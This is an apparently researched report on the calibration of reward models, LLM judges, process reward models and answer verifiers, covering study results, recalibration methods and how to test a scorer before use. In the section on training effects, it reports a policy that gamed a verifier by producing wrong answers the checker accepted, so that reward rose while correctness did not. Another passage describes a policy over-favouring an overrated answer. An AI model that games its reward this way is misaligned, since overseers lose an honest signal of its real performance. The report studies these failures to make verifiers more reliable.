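A judge can output its confidence in words or numbers, and this stated confidence need not be derived from any score. Afrin and Shihab prompted 13 judges for the probability that a single answer was correct. The answers covered eight tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension and programming, with 40 items each. A small Qwen2.5 model generated the answers for the main experiments.

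| Judge | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Eight small open models (1.1 to 7 billion parameters) | 0.414 |
| Four newer open models (7 to 9 billion) | 0.299 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 |
| Giving 50% to every answer | 0.250 |

On average, both groups of open models did worse than a judge that always gives 50% confidence. Among the first eight, some combinations of judge and task reached 0.875, the score a judge would get by being certain and wrong on 21 of 24 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better than constant 50% confidence.

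The average ECE for the eight small judges was 39 points. Afrin and Shihab computed it on groups of 24 answers split into four bins, so chance could account for up to 16 of those points. The Brier scores, which don't depend on bins, were also poor, and this supports the conclusion that the judges were poorly calibrated. Most of the judges tested were small and weak, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only flagship model, so these results don't establish how well the best judges of 2026 are calibrated.

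Confidence in one answer also differs from confidence in a comparison. A judge might overrate every answer from a weak model by 30 points and still reliably pick the better of two answers. Afrin and Shihab note that pairwise preferences need their own calibration test.

They also tested whether a difference in accuracy between two tasks, meaning the share of judged answers that are correct, predicts unreliable confidence scores. They adjusted the judges' confidence on one task, applied the same adjustment to another, and measured how much it changed the Brier score there. The correlation between that change and the difference in accuracy was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from a second model, it fell to 0.09. A large difference in accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether the adjustment would still work. This result doesn't directly apply to a reward model's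 drop on a newer benchmark, because the study measured how often the judged answers were correct, while the benchmark measures how often the reward model judges correctly.

### What the Ties score measures

Malik and colleagues describe the Ties domain of RewardBench 2 as a test of whether a reward model is well calibrated between equally valid answers. They don't use "calibrated" to mean that confidence matches observed frequency.

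A typical prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and many wrong ones. The score depends on whether the reward model rates every correct answer above every wrong one, and whether the gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 3.0, green 2.6, blue 2.5 and brown 1.0. Both conditions hold, because the lowest correct answer is 1.5 points above brown and the correct answers are within 0.5 points of each other.

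The second condition matters in reinforcement learning. If red scored 9.0 and green 2.6, switching from green to red would increase the policy's reward more than switching from brown to green. The policy could end up answering "red" every time without becoming any more correct.

A good Ties score doesn't imply calibrated probabilities. The original scores give a 60% probability that red is better than green, although the two answers are equally good and the probability should be 50%. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises that probability to 98% but doesn't change the Ties score, because every gap between scores grows by the same factor.

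A calibrated model can also fail on Ties. A model that can't tell colours apart might give every answer nearly the same score, with tiny random differences. Its confidence in each comparison would be close to 50%, which is appropriate for guessing, but some wrong answers would score above correct ones.

A reward model can improve on RewardBench 2 overall without improving on Ties. Skywork's new 8B Llama model scores almost 9 points higher overall than its older 27B model, but it scores 81.2 on Ties, compared with 81.8 for the older model. LMUnit, a trained judge based on Llama 3.1 70B, scores 90.6 on Ties.

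### The missing link between overfitting and miscalibration

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether overfitting to a reward-model benchmark makes confidence less reliable on new data. The existing studies each cover part of the question. *RewardUQ* and the OPRM researchers measured calibration on RewardBench, and Thies and colleagues measured it on RewardBench 2. A study linking overfitting to miscalibration would have to test the same reward models on an old and a new benchmark and vary how closely their training suits the old one.

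The models that Malik and colleagues trained on Tulu and Skywork data would suit such a study, because the Skywork data raised accuracy on RewardBench but not on RM-Bench. Both benchmarks use pairs, so the confidence figures would be comparable. A researcher could run these models on both benchmarks and record accuracy, mean confidence and ECE on each.

If the Skywork-trained model were also more confident than the Tulu-trained ones on RM-Bench, where it is no more accurate, that would support a link between fitting RewardBench and overconfidence on other benchmarks. The link would look much weaker if the extra confidence appeared only on RewardBench, where the model is more accurate. The Skywork and Tulu training sets also differ in size and in how their developers labelled them, so the study should include several training sets of equal size. Otherwise, a difference in label consistency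 could widen the score gaps and be mistaken for overfitting.

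## What miscalibration does when verifiers accept, filter or reward answers

When a scorer is overconfident on new data, the harm depends on how people use its scores. Suppose a developer uses a verifier to filter 1,000 answers, 200 of which are correct. The verifier accepts 95% of the correct answers, both on the prompts the developer used to set its threshold and on new prompts. But the share of wrong answers it accepts rises from 5% on the old prompts to 20% on the new ones.

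| Prompts | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (5% false acceptances) | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| New (20% false acceptances) | 190 | 160 | 54% |

The verifier's overall accuracy falls by only 12 points, from 95% to 83%, while the accepted set gets 29 points worse. Wrong answers outnumber correct ones four to one, so a small rise in false acceptances lets many of them through. The general formula is:

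$$\text{share correct} = \frac{b\,a}{b\,a + (1-b)\,f}$$

Here b is the share of all answers that are correct, a is the share of correct answers accepted, and f is the share of wrong answers accepted. Harder prompts can do the same damage even if the verifier's error rates don't change. If only 5% of the answers are correct, a false-acceptance rate of 5% means that about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

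Calibrated confidence would protect the developer from both changes. If the verifier is calibrated on the new prompts and accepts only answers with at least 80% confidence, at least 80% of the accepted answers will be correct however hard the prompts are, although fewer answers will pass.

### Why the top score tends to be too high

In best-of-N sampling, the scorer has often overrated the answer with the highest score. This can happen even if the scorer's ECE over all answers is zero.

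Suppose half the prompts are easy and the generator always answers them correctly. The other half are so hard that it always fails. A verifier gives a score of 0.8 to every answer on the easy prompts. On the hard prompts, it gives 0.8 to a quarter of the answers and 0 to the rest. Of the answers that score 0.8, 80% are correct, and none of the answers that score 0 are correct, so the verifier is perfectly calibrated.

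Now the generator writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. On a hard prompt, the chance that at least one answer scores 0.8 is 1 − 0.75¹⁶, or 99%. So almost every kept answer scores 0.8, but only half are correct. With four answers per prompt, 59% of the kept answers that score 0.8 would be correct.

The verifier's scores are on average 20 points too low on the easy prompts and 20 points too high on the hard ones. Pooling all the answers hides both errors. Selecting the top-scoring answer exposes the errors on the hard prompts, because each extra answer is another chance for a wrong one to score 0.8. If the verifier were calibrated on each prompt separately, and its errors on different answers were independent, the top score would stay calibrated.

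In this example, selection makes the 80% misleading but misses no correct answers, because the hard prompts have none. When a prompt has both correct and wrong answers, an overrated wrong answer can displace a correct one. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained verifiers to score coding agents' attempts at fixing software bugs. With fewer than 5,000 training examples, a verifier could make worse choices as the number of attempts grew. With more than 20,000, extra attempts generally helped. The researchers suspect that a larger pool is more likely to contain an attempt unlike the training data, and one wrong attempt with a very high score is enough to spoil the choice.

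### Process reward models overestimate success

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers often train one by having a language model finish a partial solution many times and recording how often it reaches the right answer. The score then estimates the chance of success from that step, so its calibration is easy to test.

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested several process reward models this way, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Six language models wrote and finished the solutions. The problems came from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, and from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American school competition.

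To correct the scores, they collected success rates on 500 problems from MATH's training set. They replaced the reward model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success rate, such as 10%, 50% and 90%, and trained only that layer. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction down to a cautious lower bound. The table gives ECE in percentage points and uses the 50% quantile as the corrected score.

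| Language model writing the solutions | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 9.4 | 23.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 15.5 | 14.1 | 40.1 | 8.7 |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 9.8 | 8.6 | 35.5 | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 13.1 | 9.1 | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 11.0 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 6.9 |

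Most of the error comes from scores that are too high. Before correction, they account for 97% of the squared error for the last model on AIME.

Park and colleagues say that overestimation is worst for weaker generators, and on MATH500 the error is largest for the two Llama Instruct models. On AIME, however, the order is nearly reversed. The smallest Llama solves 0.4% of those problems in one attempt and has the smallest error, while the two DeepSeek models solve 8% and 14% and have the largest. A weak model's mistakes may be obvious enough to earn low scores, while a stronger model's failed solutions look sound for longer, but the researchers didn't test this. The smallest Llama's corrected error of 0.4 is also easy to achieve, because when a model almost never succeeds, predicting a success rate near zero for every problem gives an ECE near zero.

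Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, explain why the generator matters by splitting the error in two:

$$r - q_{\text{use}} = (r - q_{\text{train}}) + (q_{\text{train}} - q_{\text{use}})$$

Here r is the score, q_train is the chance that the model used to make the training labels would succeed from this step, and q_use is the same chance for the model now writing the solution. Suppose the score is 0.75, and the labelling model would succeed 70% of the time but a weaker model only 40%. The score is then 35 points too high for the weaker model. Five of those points are error in estimating the labelling model's chance of success. The other 30 come from using the scorer with a different generator, so more data from the labelling model can't remove them.

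Their experiments on maths problems with images support this. With the same generator in training and testing, the errors in the scores centred on zero for familiar kinds of problems but were much larger on a geometry dataset left out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model finished the solutions, scores were too high on average even on familiar problems.

Their correction gives the reward model several output layers and trains a small network to predict which ones to rely on for each partial solution. It then shifts weight towards the lower scores. Average ECE on four benchmarks fell from 25.7 to 18.6 points, and best-of-16 accuracy rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. Shifting weight towards low scores suits a scorer that overestimates, but it would make an underconfident scorer worse.

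### Corrections fitted on one set of problems

A correction fitted on moderately hard problems may not work on harder ones. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, tested this with three process reward models and the same six generators. Their method uses optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another, to turn each raw score into a distribution of possible success rates. The mapping also depends on the reward model's internal representation of the solution. The method can give any quantile without retraining, and it never gives a higher quantile a lower value than a lower quantile, as can happen when a model learns each quantile separately.

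They fitted this method and a version of quantile regression on MATH problems, then applied both to AIME problems that neither had used. These are ECE figures in percentage points, averaged over the six generators:

| Process reward model | Problems | Before | Quantile regression | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | MATH500 | 28 | 16 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | AIME | 66 | 48 | 32 |
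| ReasonEval-7B | MATH500 | 25 | 18 | 14 |
| ReasonEval-7B | AIME | 66 | 52 | 44 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | MATH500 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | AIME | 35 | 50 | 47 |

The MATH500 figures include data used for fitting, so they make both corrections look better than they are. On AIME, optimal transport halves the Qwen scorer's error, but an error of 32 points remains. For Math-Shepherd, both corrections worsen calibration on AIME. Ma and colleagues say that their method depends on how well the original scorer ranks solutions and is sensitive to changes in the problems.

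These results are much less encouraging than those of Park and colleagues, whose quantile regression left an average error of about 7 points on AIME. The two studies aren't directly comparable. Even before correction, the same scorer's average error on AIME is 38 points in the earlier study and 66 in the later one. Ma and colleagues also adapted quantile regression for their comparison rather than rerunning the original exactly. Until someone explains the difference, it is unwise to assume that a correction fitted on one set of problems will hold on a harder one.

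### How calibration error can bias training

When a verifier supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, every attempt's score affects the update, including those that would never win a best-of-N comparison. Shum and colleagues compare the update from the verifier's score r with the ideal update from the true outcome c, which is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{actual} = \mathbb{E}[\,r\,\nabla \log \pi\,], \qquad \text{ideal} = \mathbb{E}[\,c\,\nabla \log \pi\,]$$

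The term ∇ log π is the change to the policy that makes an attempt more likely, and the average runs over the policy's attempts. They define the bias from miscalibration as:

$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,(r - \mathbb{E}[c \mid r])\,\nabla \log \pi\,\bigr]$$

E[c | r] is the share of attempts with score r that are correct. If only 60% of attempts that score 0.9 are correct, the update gives each of them 0.3 too much weight. This bias is zero for a calibrated verifier, and Shum and colleagues conclude that the actual update then equals the ideal one.

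That conclusion doesn't hold in general. Suppose a coding agent chooses equally often between a thorough fix, which works 60% of the time, and a quick patch, which works 40% of the time. The slope formula from the Canberra example, p(1 − p) times the score difference, gives the pull towards the thorough fix:

| Verifier | Score for thorough fix | Score for quick patch | ECE | Pull towards thorough fix |
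|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rates | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | +0.05 |
| Same score for everything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Every score 0.2 too high | 0.8 | 0.6 | 20 points | +0.05 |
| Overrates quick patches | 0.5 | 0.7 | 20 points | −0.05 |

The second verifier is perfectly calibrated because half of all attempts succeed, but the agent learns nothing from it. The third has a large expected calibration error (ECE), which does no harm here because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the differences between them. The fourth has the same ECE but trains the agent to prefer the worse method.

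Calibration error therefore biases training when it differs between attempts at the same task. A verifier used as a reward must also distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones. Shum and colleagues measure this separately with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Two verifiers that select equally well

Shum and colleagues began this analysis after a surprising result with two verifiers they had trained on 20,000 examples each. Picking the best of several attempts with verifier A raised the share of bugs fixed by 4.7 points, and verifier B raised it by 4.5. But when they used the verifiers as rewards, training with A improved the agent smoothly, while training with B was unstable and eventually collapsed.

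A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its ECE was about a third as large. B often gave correct attempts low scores and wrong attempts high ones. Selection tests reveal such errors only when the errors change which attempt ranks first.

In a later experiment, the researchers trained agents on four kinds of reward and tested them on coding tasks outside their main benchmark. Their final verifier, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 examples. The poorly calibrated verifier had similar selection accuracy.

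| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM and unit tests | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Unit tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The gap between SWE-RM and the poorly calibrated verifier ranges from 8 to 16 points. This is strong evidence that selection accuracy is a poor guide to a verifier's value as a reward, but it doesn't show that calibration alone caused the gap. The poorly calibrated verifier also had a lower AUC and was trained on only 5,000 examples from a single source. A cleaner test would distort one verifier's scores without changing how it ranks attempts.

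### False rejections by rule-based verifiers

In mathematics, the verifier is often a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three such programs on answers to problems from four training datasets. It used GPT-4o's judgments as the ground truth, and these agreed closely with human annotators' judgments on a sample of 1,000.

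More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they rejected an average of 14% of the correct answers from a strong reasoning model, and 22% on the hardest dataset. A program may fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes". *TinyV* (2025), a study of the same problem, traces most false rejections to ordinary words in the answer or the reference.

The problem grows as generators improve, because stronger models give correct answers that are longer and more varied. It is also worse outside mathematics. One of the programs accepted only 47% of the correct answers to a set of general science questions.

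A language model can give rejected answers a second check. Huang and colleagues ran several models on answers that one program had failed to accept, about 17% of which were actually correct:

| Model giving the second check | Share of its acceptances that are right | Share of correct answers it recovers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 68% | 49% |
| The same model, trained further as a verifier | 73% | 62% |
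| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 79% | 59% |
| xVerify 3B | 90% | 78% |
| general-verifier 1.5B | 90% | 86% |

As in the filtering example, few of the answers are correct, so even small error rates matter. The 1.5B model's figures imply that it accepts only about 5% of the wrong answers, yet nearly a third of the answers it accepts are wrong. When the model and the program work together, more than 98% of all accepted answers are still right, because the program has already accepted most of the correct ones.

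### What each kind of error does in training

False rejections and false acceptances have similar effects on training if they occur at random. Correct answers then get an average reward of a and wrong ones get f, the acceptance rates in the filtering formula, so the policy learns from the difference a − f. That difference is 0.90 for the verifier on its old prompts (0.95 − 0.05) and 0.75 on the new ones (0.95 − 0.20). For a program that rejects 22% of correct answers and accepts almost no wrong ones, it is about 0.78. The program would train a policy at about the same speed as the verifier on new prompts, though the program is a far better filter.

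However, verifier errors are rarely random. If a program rejects correct answers because their format is unusual, the policy can learn to use the expected format, which does little harm. If a model accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce more of it, and then the false-acceptance rate measured before training no longer applies.

The training runs by Huang and colleagues show both effects. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with the program alone, then with second checks by the 1.5B model before and after its extra training. Average accuracy on six maths tests reached 55.0% with the program alone, 57.3% with the untrained second checker, and only 55.6% with the trained one, even though the trained checker had done better on both measures in the table. After about 450 training steps, the trained checker's rewards rose sharply while correctness, as graded by GPT-4o, did not,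 because the policy had found wrong answers that the checker accepted.

With xVerify 3B, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grading throughout training. This result comes from only one run, but Huang and colleagues recommend this type of verifier when training needs a model-based one.

### When a correct ranking is enough

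Best-of-N sampling and beam search, which keeps the most promising partial solutions at each step, use only the order of the scores. Calibration can therefore get much worse with little effect on selection, as Shum and colleagues found when they varied the ratio of correct to wrong attempts in the training data. Changing it from 2:1 to 1:8 raised ECE from 12 to 54 points on attempts by their stronger agent, but the share of bugs fixed by the highest-scoring of 32 attempts fell only from 71.0% to 70.6%.

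The order of an ordinary reward model's scores is meaningful only among answers to the same prompt. Scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale, so a single acceptance threshold for all prompts makes no sense.

Accepting answers above a stated confidence, sending doubtful ones to a person and deciding how many answers to generate all require correct probabilities. If each answer has an independent chance p of being correct, the number needed for a chance C of at least one correct answer is:

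$$N = \frac{\log(1 - C)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

At an estimated success rate of 90%, two answers are enough to reach C = 0.99. If the true rate is 30%, it takes 13, and stopping at two gives only a 51% chance that at least one is correct.

Park and colleagues used this formula to set the number of answers for each question, up to 64. They used the original process reward model to rank the answers in every case, so only the probability estimates differed. The table gives accuracy on MATH500:

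| Language model | One answer | Always 64 answers | Number set by original scores | Number set by corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% |

The original scores were so high that the formula gave about one answer per question, which lost nearly all the benefit of sampling. With the corrected scores, the researchers kept most of the benefit while generating 64% of the full number of answers for Llama and 23% for Qwen. On AIME, the formula still gave at least 91% of the full number with every language model, so the corrected scores saved very little computation.

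## Testing, recalibrating and reporting a scorer before use

A correction works only if its labelled data resembles the task, and public benchmarks rarely do. Anyone who plans to act on a scorer's confidence therefore needs a small test of their own. Suppose a company wants a reward model to choose between answers from its customer-support chatbot, and wants staff to check the doubtful choices. It could proceed like this:

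1. Draw 800 customer questions at random from last month's logs. The reward model was trained earlier, so it can't have seen them.
2. Have the chatbot write two answers to each question, with the settings it uses for customers.
3. Ask people who can't see the scores to pick the better answer. Show the answers in random order, and have a second person label some of the pairs to find out how often people disagree.
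4. Split the questions at random into a fitting set and a test set of 400 each. All answers to the same question go into the same set.
5. Measure accuracy, mean confidence and calibration separately for each domain, such as billing and troubleshooting.
6. Fit a correction on the fitting set and check it on the test set.
7. Repeat the test with new answers when the chatbot changes.

Step 2 uses the chatbot's own answers because a reward model can be worse at judging them than at judging other models' answers. If the company plans to pick the best of 16 answers, it should also label some of the top-scoring answers, since selection favours those that the scorer overrates.

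The test set is a fair check only while nobody uses it to make choices. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a set of recommendations for benchmark designers, likens repeated attempts to improve on a popular benchmark to reusing a validation set. A company that tries ten corrections and keeps the one with the best test result is reusing its test set in the same way, on a smaller scale.

Step 7 is easy to skip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that reward scores drift as a policy improves during reinforcement learning, which invalidates a correction fitted to an earlier version. A quick retest with 100 new labels will catch a large fall in accuracy, but its margin of error at 75% accuracy is more than 8 points.

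### How many labels the test needs

For a random sample of n pairs and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about:

$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 labelled pairs and 75% accuracy, the margin of error is plus or minus 4 points. If the company splits its 400 test pairs evenly between billing and troubleshooting, the margin for each domain is 6 points at the same accuracy. The 160 instruction-following prompts in RewardBench 2 give a margin of about 8 points at 40% accuracy. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

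The formula fails near 0% and 100%. For example, it gives a margin of error of zero for a reward model that gets 20 out of 20 pairs right. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard adjustment that adds about two successes and two failures before applying the formula. This turns 20 out of 20 into 22 out of 24, or 92% plus or minus 11 points.

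Two reward models tested on the same pairs need a different calculation, because only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right affect the comparison. Suppose model A alone is right on 40 of the 400 pairs, and model B alone on 24. A's lead is 4 points, with a margin of about:

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{40 + 24}}{400} = 3.9 \text{ points}$$

If the company had tested them on separate sets of 400 pairs, the margin would have been about 6 points.

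### When a judge supplies the labels

Using a judge instead of people saves money but biases the result. Let θ be the true share of pairs on which the reward model is right. Suppose the judge approves a right choice with probability q₁ and rejects a wrong one with probability q₀. The share it approves is then:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

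Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7. With this judge, a reward model with a true accuracy of 50% appears to score 60%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% appears to score 84%. The second formula corrects this bias, but q₁ and q₀ have to be estimated from a sample that people have also labelled.

If that sample has 100 right and 100 wrong choices and the true accuracy is 50%, the corrected figure has a margin of about 9 points, no matter how many pairs the judge labels. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of 7 points, so this judge adds nothing useful. If q₁ and q₀ were both 0.95, the margin would be about 3 points, and the judge would be worth using.

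Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of right answers changes, provided q₁ and q₀ stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where they differed between two models. On a set of biology questions, the language model Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When Mistral Large judged the answers, Gemma scored 12.7 points lower than Qwen. Correcting both scores with the same q₁ and q₀ made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the shared error rates were wrong for at least one of them.

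Fiedler got better results from PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them. If the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks towards zero. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but the 14.9-point lead was too large.

The same thing could happen when comparing reward models. A judge biased toward long answers will approve more of the mistakes made by a reward model with the same bias. The company should therefore estimate q₁ and q₀ separately for each reward model it compares.

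### Fitting a temperature

Temperature scaling divides every score difference by one number, T:

$$P(A \succ B) = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{T}\right)$$

A T above 1 lowers the confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. The best T is the one with the lowest average loss on the fitting set, using the same loss as in training. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the company's 400 fitting pairs have only two sizes of score gap:

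| Score gap | Pairs | Choices that are right | Original confidence | Confidence at T = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 200 | 160 (80%) | 95% | 80% |
| 1.0 | 200 | 120 (60%) | 73% | 61% |

The average loss is 0.681 at T = 1, 0.604 at T = 1.5, 0.587 at T = 2.2 and 0.606 at T = 4. It is lowest at about T = 2.2, and using that temperature reduces the ECE on these pairs from 14 points to less than 1. If staff check only choices below 90% confidence, then with the original scores they would check none of the pairs with a gap of 3.0, although one in five of those choices is wrong.

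Real fits use many different gaps but work the same way. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each of its reward models on 11,026 preference pairs and tested each one on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. Fitting a single temperature takes far fewer than 11,026 pairs because it means estimating only one number.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

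Platt scaling turns a score s into the probability sigmoid(as + b). The offset b, which temperature scaling lacks, helps with verifiers that score one answer at a time. Suppose a verifier gives 50% to answers that are right only 20% of the time. Temperature scaling can't change this, because 50% corresponds to a score of zero, and zero divided by any T is still zero. Platt scaling can correct it to 20% with b = −1.39.

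For pairs, b should be zero. With b = 0.5, two answers with equal scores would each have a 62% chance of beating the other, which is impossible. Setting b to zero turns Platt scaling into temperature scaling with T = 1/a.

Isotonic regression sorts the judgments by score and fits a step function that never decreases, without assuming a particular curve. If four equal groups, from lowest to highest score, are right 55%, 70%, 65% and 90% of the time, it merges the middle two and gives both 67.5%. It can correct more complicated errors than the other methods, but it also follows chance variation more closely. The scikit-learn software library's guide, *Probability calibration*, recommends isotonic regression only with more than about 1,000 examples, and the two-number method for small samples.

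More flexible methods don't always do better, even with enough data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared several corrections on image and text classifiers. For one network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it only to 5.0%.

All these methods need labels from outside the reward model's training data. A model is usually more accurate on pairs it has trained on, so a correction fitted on those pairs leaves its confidence too high on new ones.

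None of these recalibration methods can correct a wrong ranking within a pair, because they use only the scores and never give a higher score a lower probability. If the reward model gives Sydney 2.0 and Canberra 0.5, dividing the difference by a temperature T above 1 makes the model less confident in Sydney but still leaves Sydney ahead. On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, where the older Skywork model is right only 42% of the time, even an infinite temperature would lower its confidence only to 50%. Isotonic regression can give two answers the same probability, but a tie doesn't show which answer is better.

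### Why a correction may not work elsewhere

Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting data and the test data come from the same distribution. This assumption fails when the pairs in a public benchmark are easier than the pairs the model scores in use. Suppose the company's reward model is right on 95% of benchmark pairs with a gap of 3.0. A temperature fitted on those pairs would be about 1, so the scores would seem to need no correction, even though the temperature fitted on the company's own data is 2.2.

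Combining domains can also hide opposite errors, such as overconfidence on troubleshooting and underconfidence on billing, and a single temperature would leave both in place. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), a study of models trained to choose between fixed options, fits an extra temperature for each type of question. According to the paper, even this can't help when one source is overconfident and another of the same type is underconfident.

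### The September 2026 audit of judges

Afrin and Shihab tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. For each judge, they fitted corrections on 24 answers from one task, such as school mathematics, and applied them to 24 answers from another, such as summarization. Repeating this for every ordered pair of eight tasks, with 13 judges and a second set of answers for eight of those judges, gave 1,176 transfers. They also fitted corrections on 16 other answers from the new task.

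These are the results for the eight main judges, whose average Brier score was 0.414 before correction:

| Correction | Change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature, from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling, from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
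| Temperature, from 16 labels on the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, from 16 labels on the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Correcting with 16 labels from the target task worked better than with 24 from another task. Even the best correction lowers the average Brier score only to 0.243, barely better than the 0.250 from assigning 50% to every answer. Most of the gain probably comes from making very overconfident judges less confident.

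Platt scaling was riskier to transfer because the intercept b partly reflects the share of correct answers on the old task. In a fifth of the fits, the slope a shrank almost to zero, so the judge gave nearly every answer the same confidence. That confidence is badly wrong if the new task has a very different share of correct answers.

Corrections transferred from another task did more harm to stronger judges, whose confidence was better calibrated to begin with. Platt scaling fitted on another task gave worse results in 55% of transfers for four newer open judges, and it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average Brier score by 0.052. With 16 labels from the new task, Platt scaling lowered Claude's Brier score by 0.052 and made no transfer worse.

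A correction may not transfer safely from one task to another, even when the share of correct answers is similar on both. Suppose a judge gives half the answers 75% confidence and half 25% on each task, and is calibrated on the old one. On the new task, the answers with 75% confidence are right only 25% of the time, and the others 75% of the time. Half the answers are correct on each task, but every confidence value is off by 50 points on the new one.

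A large gap can in principle prove that a correction has failed, if the judge's mean confidence hasn't changed to match. Afrin and Shihab turned this into a statistical test, which first subtracts an allowance for sampling error. With K corrections, a 5% error rate and n labels from each task, the allowance is:

$$6\sqrt{\frac{\log\left(4(K+1)/0.05\right)}{2n}}$$

For six corrections and 16 labels, this threshold is 267 percentage points, so no possible gap is large enough for the test to reject a correction. With 1,024 labels per task, the threshold is still 33 points. In simulations with that many labels, the test caught only 13% of the corrections with an error above 10 points. The test can only reject corrections, so passing it does not show that a correction is accurate.

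The audit also tried two methods that adapt a correction using unlabelled data from the new task. Each depends on an assumption, and neither assumption held for these tasks:

- Importance weighting gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. It assumes that similar inputs are equally likely to be correct on both tasks, and that the two tasks overlap. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell the tasks apart almost perfectly, so there was no overlap to use, and the weighted correction did no better than the ordinary one.
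- Label-shift correction assumes that only the share of correct answers has changed, and that correct answers still get the same range of scores as before. It raised the average Brier score by 0.023 and made 49% of transfers worse.

Both methods worked in simulations where their assumptions were true, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the failures. A better measure of similarity than word counts might still find some overlap.

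These results come from judges stating their confidence in single answers. A reward model that compares pairs avoids the problem with b, but its best temperature can still vary by task.

### Private and refreshed tests

A company's own test shows how a scorer performs on the company's task, but outsiders can't use it to compare scorers. A public benchmark allows such comparisons until its items leak into training data or developers tune their models to it. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes two alternatives. In private benchmarking, a trusted third party runs models on hidden items. In dynamic benchmarking, the organisers keep adding items newer than the models' training data.

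Private tests are slow to run, and outsiders can't check their labels, which matters because public access let researchers find the giveaway boxes in RewardBench's maths pairs. Refreshed tests are easier to inspect, but a score from March isn't directly comparable with one from September. The organisers can partly solve this by running a few old reward models on every new version. If their scores also drop 5 points, the new items are probably harder.

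A new set also needs replacing eventually. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, points out that a static test can enter training data over time even if it was clean at release. It mentions easier protections too, such as hiding the answers or adding a canary string. A canary string is a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the test out of their data, but it works only if they look for it.

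### Testing where reward models disagree most

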